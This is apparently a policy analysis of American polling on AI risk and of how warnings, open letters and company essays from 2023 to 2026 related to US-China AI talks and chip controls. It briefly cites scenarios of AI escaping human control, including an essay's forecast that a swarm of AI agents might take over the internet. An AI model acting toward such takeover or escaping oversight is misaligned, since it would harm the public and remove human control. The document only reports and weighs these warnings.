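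When politicians warn about losing America's lead in AI, much of their audience may not think that lead exists. In Pew's survey, 36% of adults thought that China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought that the United States was, and 18% thought that the two were about equal. The remaining third weren't sure. Some people who think the United States is behind may want to catch up, while others may decide that the race is already lost. Pew's published breakdown doesn't compare how important AI leadership is to people who gave different answers.

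### How many people fear extinction

Small differences in how polls label levels of risk can also make fear of AI look widespread or uncommon. Politico's 63% combined the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk, and the 26% who saw a moderate one. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

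The two results are closer than they look. Without Politico's moderate group, 37% remain, 4 points more than in the later poll. A newspaper could fairly report either that most Americans think AI might kill everyone or that most don't see a high risk of it.

In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of respondents saw such a risk and didn't choose one. Some of them may have thought that AI's benefits were worth the danger, or that a pause would fail or help China.

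People can also believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But only 26% of Politico's respondents thought these leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

Support for cooperation may depend more on what people fear about AI than on how much they fear it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents that act on their own. Someone who mainly fears misuse could reasonably want to keep the technology away from China, while someone who fears that nobody can control it has less reason to care which country builds it. An urgency message about loss of control might therefore build more support for a treaty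 than one about terrorists or hostile governments, though no poll can establish this.

### Support for an agreement

Few of these polls asked about an international agreement on AI. The AI Policy Institute's survey came close by asking about coordinating with allies on standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. That is much less than the 85% in NTI's poll, even though allies are easier partners than China. The institute's question did not include an unpopular alternative to make coordination look better.

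Support was higher in surveys about particular dangers. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, surveyed 3,610 registered voters in 2024. They favored working toward both an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects and a treaty to prohibit AI-controlled weapons.

University of Maryland researchers later asked again about a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first evaluated arguments for and against, including that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons anyway, and 74% then favored the treaty. This is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty, because it suggests that a large majority can still favor a treaty after hearing the argument that the other side would cheat. But voters may find it easier to give up one kind of weapon than a technology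 that could also cure diseases and raise incomes.

Attitudes toward China are less hostile than the race messages might suggest. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that more than half of the public supports cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. The question was about foreign policy in general, and someone can favor trade and talks with China while opposing foreign inspectors in American data centers.

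In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, Americans showed no clear preference between national and international AI rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Individual Americans may still have had preferences that cancelled out in the average. For example, if making a proposal international made Democrats 8 points more likely to pick it and an equal number of Republicans 8 points less likely, the average effect would be zero.

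The Chinese result also doesn't show opposition to a treaty. Each proposal had either national or international rules, so respondents couldn't choose both, and a person who prefers national rules might accept an agreement as an addition. People in China may also have more confidence in their own government's rules than in rules that other powers helped to write. The other polls described here are all American, so they can't show how the Chinese public would react to a message about shared danger, or whether a promise to keep an agreement would be popular there.

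### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans disagree much less about safety measures than about leadership. The table shows the gap on several questions. Politico's figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and Pew's include people who lean toward a party.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% |
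| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons (University of Maryland) | 77% | 75% |
| Coordinating with allies on AI standards (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 49% |
| Export controls on AI (AI Policy Institute) | 61% | 72% |
| A pause in AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| US leadership extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% |

The gap between the parties is at most 6 points on the first three questions, which concern control and agreements, and 20 points on leadership. Advocates of cooperation may therefore divide the parties less by promising control over AI than by asking Americans to care less about leading. In NTI's poll, Democrats clearly supported working with China more than Republicans did, but Yu reports that about three-quarters of Republicans also supported it.

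Fear of extinction wasn't especially partisan in Politico's poll, where 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The later ABC News poll found a wider gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk, but the two polls used different questions, so they can't show whether opinion has changed. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," which could make the subject more partisan.

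Opinions on rivalry with China differ strongly by age. Pew found that 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those 65 and older considered American leadership extremely or very important. In NTI's poll, 15% of voters aged 18 to 29 and 46% of those 65 and older thought the United States should treat China as a rival in AI. Older voters are probably more receptive to messages about a race with China.

The evidence on age and worry is less consistent. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about how fast AI was developing. Young people may like using AI and still think companies are developing it too quickly. A campaign that assumes older people are more worried about every aspect of AI could choose the wrong audience.

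### Before and after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face incident and the warnings that followed seem likely to change public opinion. To measure any change, pollsters need to ask similar samples the same question before and after, because new wording could change the answers by itself.

The best available comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The answers changed little, with 53% expecting more harm and 34% more good in September. But someone who had become much more afraid of a catastrophe might not have changed their answer about daily life. Quinnipiac's 73% figure for concern about human survival doesn't show whether fear rose over the summer, because the poll doesn't compare it with an earlier one.

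The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) contains another pair of surveys with the same core questions about AI. The first covered 1,330 adults from February 17 to March 20, and the second covered 1,320 from June 16 to July 19. The second survey ended too early to capture much reaction to the incident. Even in August, most of Engagious' focus-group participants hadn't heard of it. The second survey's results could serve as a baseline if Annenberg repeats the questions.

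In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, however, fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in the University of Maryland's later survey. The two trends involve different subjects, different samples and partly different periods, so one didn't necessarily affect the other. Still, campaigners can't assume that support for agreements will rise as people become more worried.

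### Whether AI changes votes

A politician can ignore an 86% majority if few of those people would vote differently because of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without intending to change their own vote.

Opinions about how politicians handle AI are less settled than opinions about the politicians themselves. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, only 2% weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's performance as president, but 29% weren't sure about his handling of AI policy, including 42% of Republicans. These voters might be open to a message about AI danger, but they might also follow Trump if he told them to ignore it, as research on the nuclear ban treaty suggests some would.

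The same survey found that 76% prioritized safety over innovation in AI and 12% prioritized innovation. Candidates who promise safety could gain a large advantage from this preference, but only if voters see a difference between the candidates, and many don't. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of the people in each party thought their own party was better at handling the issue.

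Researchers could measure how much AI matters in an election by asking voters to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes, immigration and other issues vary at random. If supporting an AI treaty rather than opposing it raised a candidate's share of the vote by 3 percentage points, and a position on taxes raised it by 15, a party would have little reason to campaign on the treaty, even if three-quarters of voters liked it. The experiment could also test a promise to beat China to superintelligence.

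## What followed real warnings and appeals for cooperation

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and company heads have warned about AI. Some asked countries to act together, and others asked the United States to get ahead. Their appeals are public, and so is much of what companies and governments did afterwards.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. They named no rival country. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and include all key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree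 quickly.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. The obvious explanation is competition, since a company that stopped alone would have lost ground. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a different explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any significant way. He argues that researchers would have learned little from the extra time, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. Amodei has an interest in this explanation because his company was among those asked to stop. His explanation also leaves out other uses for the time, such as writing laws, though few legislatures could have passed one in six months.

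The one-sentence statement on extinction, published that May, called for much less. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk should be a "global priority," so company heads could sign without promising to change anything. Eight days later, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. The statement may not have prompted this decision, since Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it appeared.

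At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that international cooperation was the best way to deal with many of the risks. Governments were now describing a shared danger themselves, but they set no limit on AI development and arranged no inspections.

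The agreement at the Bletchley summit on the danger of AI did not last. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance argued that too many rules could destroy the AI industry in its early days, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the final declaration. Both countries had changed governments since Bletchley.

### How the race message spread

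In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected AGI within a few years and wanted the United States to respond with a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity to beat China. That November, the congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commission, but Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race back to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

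Companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation and for government spending. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

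Not everyone who spread the message had a commercial motive. Some of the people behind the Biden administration's 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China had worked on catastrophic risks, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release that November, more officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first.

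This is the clearest real case of urgency and rivalry growing together, but it doesn't prove that urgency caused the policy. The chip restrictions began a month before ChatGPT came out and also had ordinary military purposes.

Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors about how technology companies used the race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The history shows that companies repeated the message and often gained from the policies that followed, but not what officials would have done without the companies. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, previously funded OpenAI and groups that helped shape Biden's policy.

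Trump's officials still talked about a race but disagreed with their predecessors about how to win it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. On this view, selling chips abroad helps. Biden's officials had thought that winning meant keeping the best chips away from China. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a similar division between "hawks," who want to keep American technology from rivals, and people who fear that strict controls encourage rivals to develop better technology themselves. A race message can therefore increase the sense of rivalry without indicating which policy a government should choose.

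In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his veto message he mainly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it, but this case suggests that the tactic is less reliable than that.

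The following year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House approved the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents had persuaded senators that states needed to be able to protect their residents, regardless of what China did.

### Whether the race is real

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri accepts that AI creates real national security problems, but he objects to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to get ahead. In his view, this belief depends on three false promises.

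The first is that faster development produces a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might give up its safety rules for an advantage that disappears within months. This is a good argument about today's AI, which rivals can often imitate, but it is less convincing about AI that rapidly improves itself, because even a short lead might then grow.

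The second promise is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. But we can infer little from those standards about what would be lost if a rule stopped a company from training its next model.

The third is that deregulation improves security. Abiri expects deregulation instead to give adversaries better tools for information warfare, make biological weapons easier to obtain, and eventually lead countries to deploy AI they can't control. If he is right, each country that speeds up to protect itself makes all of them less safe.

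Someone who wants to compete with China can accept much of this and still argue that the competition exists regardless of lobbying. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. In the other, China is close behind because the United States failed to act or loosened its controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but that doesn't make its forecast wrong.

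The evidence on whether China wants to build AGI is mixed. According to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop it. But China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one place, which a large national AGI project would probably require.

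China is clearly competing with the United States in commercial and military AI, but there is much less evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. People who talk about "the AI race" often use evidence of the commercial and military competition to argue for urgent action on superintelligence.

The message also reaches people in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules, though one person's remark is only weak evidence of a wider effect. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that American efforts to hold back China's AI companies could lead to conflict and undo progress toward global safety rules.

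### A call for a ban and briefings for lawmakers

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories noted that leading companies hoped to build superintelligence within a decade, and listed dangers ranging from lost freedoms to extinction. They called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

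A politically mixed group signed the statement, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. It didn't mention China or explain how countries would enforce a ban. These omissions probably made it easier for people who disagreed about China to sign, but they also left the statement with no answer for anyone who thought a rival would ignore the ban. No major AI power adopted a ban in the following months, though this is weak evidence about the wording, because governments rarely ban a valuable technology soon after a petition.

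ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, reported briefing more than 70 British lawmakers on the danger from superintelligence between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Their backing is better evidence of political support than a count of website visitors, because a lawmaker who signs a public statement takes some risk with colleagues and voters.

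Even so, lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence may already be worried about it, and those who sign may have been reading alarming news anyway. ControlAI could test its briefings by randomly choosing 100 of 200 lawmakers' offices to contact first. If 20 of those lawmakers signed, compared with 10 of the others, the margin of error would be about as large as the 10-percentage-point difference, so ControlAI would need more offices or a larger effect to be confident that the briefings worked. It would also need to record whether lawmakers supported domestic rules, a treaty or both.

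When lawmakers ask for cooperation, critics can respond immediately by invoking a race with China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 and called for more international cooperation on AI, critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that American lawmakers calling for regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

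### Two appeals from 2026

By the summer of 2026, many of the people asking for restraint worked for the companies racing to develop AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how pressure for a slowdown grew. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

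About a week later, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei was among the signatories, and he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The two texts have similar titles and both combine urgency with cooperation, but they differ in several ways:

| | Employees' letter, July | Amodei's essay, September |
|---|---|---|
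| Time | Companies could be close to automating AI research | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet |
| Danger | AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological terrorism and economic disruption |
| Rivals | No company or country wants to slow down alone | Democracies should coordinate first, then try to include authoritarian governments |
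| Request | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace | Companies should slow down and admit outside evaluators, and governments should coordinate limits |
| Slowdown now | Not requested | Requested, without a halt to training |

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow development, not for a slowdown. They also avoided the word "pause" and didn't spell out the danger of extinction. He thinks this let people sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI was or whether it was time to act.

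The signatories disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what the tools should look like and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. So not everyone who signed can be counted as a supporter of a slowdown, let alone a treaty.

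Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Their support is less surprising given that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that a request to the government didn't oblige any company to slow down.

In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whether or not anyone else did so. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises and report incidents. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right," without committing to anything.

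The essay also contained part of a race message. Amodei warned against leaving AI to authoritarian powers and promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop the theft and unauthorized distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers.

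These conditions can reassure Americans who fear that a slowdown would let China catch up, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to see the proposal as an attempt to hold their country back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." The newspaper might have criticized any proposal from an American company, especially one whose head had long supported export controls, but its response still shows how these conditions can alienate Beijing.

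Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto mentions that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. A company that warns about its own product may impress investors with the product's power. It may also favor rules that smaller competitors would find harder to afford. We can't judge Amodei's forecast from either possibility, and an offer to let outsiders inspect the company is easier to check than his motives.

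### The responses in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration made two different objections to slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said early that September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." This is a prediction about China, so a convincing way to check China's compliance could answer it. After Amodei's essay, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. Checking compliance wouldn't answer that objection, which is about what the winner gains. Someone would have to convince Trump that the United States might win a race to superintelligence and still not control it.

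Within weeks, though, the administration made two agreements on AI safety. On September 25, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

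Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives the American public and the Chinese government little assurance that the companies will keep to it when doing so becomes expensive.

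The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also said each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

An alert channel could prevent one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It could also give the two governments practice in sharing sensitive information, which a stricter agreement would require. But it wouldn't limit what either side can build. A week after the speech, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

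On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. China objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

Accounts of what the US and Chinese leaders agreed differ in detail. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's claim about military decisions and a report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which mentions only Xi's more general appeal for human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails," but doesn't explain what those are. According to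 The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

The leaders discussed AI in November, as planned, but announced no limit on its development and no inspections. The chip restrictions and the talks moved forward together. Amodei recommended roughly this combination, though his essay may have had nothing to do with it.

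In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and called for American laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, along with limits on AI that improves itself. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was still racing toward superintelligence and encouraging others to do so, even as it tried to set them a good example.

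### Why the order of events doesn't prove cause

The United States and China were already considering official AI talks in May 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Transformer. Employees published a letter in July, Amodei published an essay in September, and the two governments then agreed to talk. The letter and essay may have affected what the governments discussed or how quickly they acted, but can't have given them the idea of holding talks.

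The letter and the talks may also share a cause. The Hugging Face break-in frightened AI researchers and would have given any government a reason to want warning of similar incidents abroad. If the break-in led to both the letter and the alert channel, the channel would have followed the letter even if no official had read it.

China and the United States also had reasons to talk that had little to do with AI safety. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before the September summit. Both governments wanted to preserve a truce in their trade war, and the AI agreement might have been a useful sign of progress while they argued about tariffs and chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant,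 who expected the leaders to begin with easier subjects to build trust. He considered AI one of the harder subjects, so a vague promise about it may have suited the leaders better than a detailed agreement.

The fact that the dialogue followed the appeals may be only weak evidence that the appeals helped bring it about. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they did. They estimate that a dialogue in September was 70% likely if the appeals mattered and 60% likely if they didn't, because talks were already under way. The dialogue should then raise their confidence only to about 54% (0.7 divided by 1.3).

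OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators is stronger evidence. Altman made it soon after Amodei's essay, publicly agreed with him and copied a specific commitment. If such a promise was 50% likely that week with the essay's influence and 10% likely without it, the same person's confidence should rise from 50% to about 83%. These probabilities are invented, and the second might be too low, because Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the need to slow down for weeks, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives."

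The White House accord falls somewhere between these cases. Amodei writes that it recommended steps similar to his own, and it came less than three weeks after his essay. But outside audits had already been proposed. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits before the accord. The companies may have influenced the accord in private, and they may have seen a voluntary promise as a way to avoid stricter laws.

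Company lobbying can also hide a message's success. If a warning persuades ten legislators to support mandatory audits while lobbyists persuade ten others to oppose them, the vote doesn't change and the warning appears to have failed. Researchers would need drafts, meeting records and interviews with officials to learn more, especially any that show what a government planned before a warning and what it changed afterwards.
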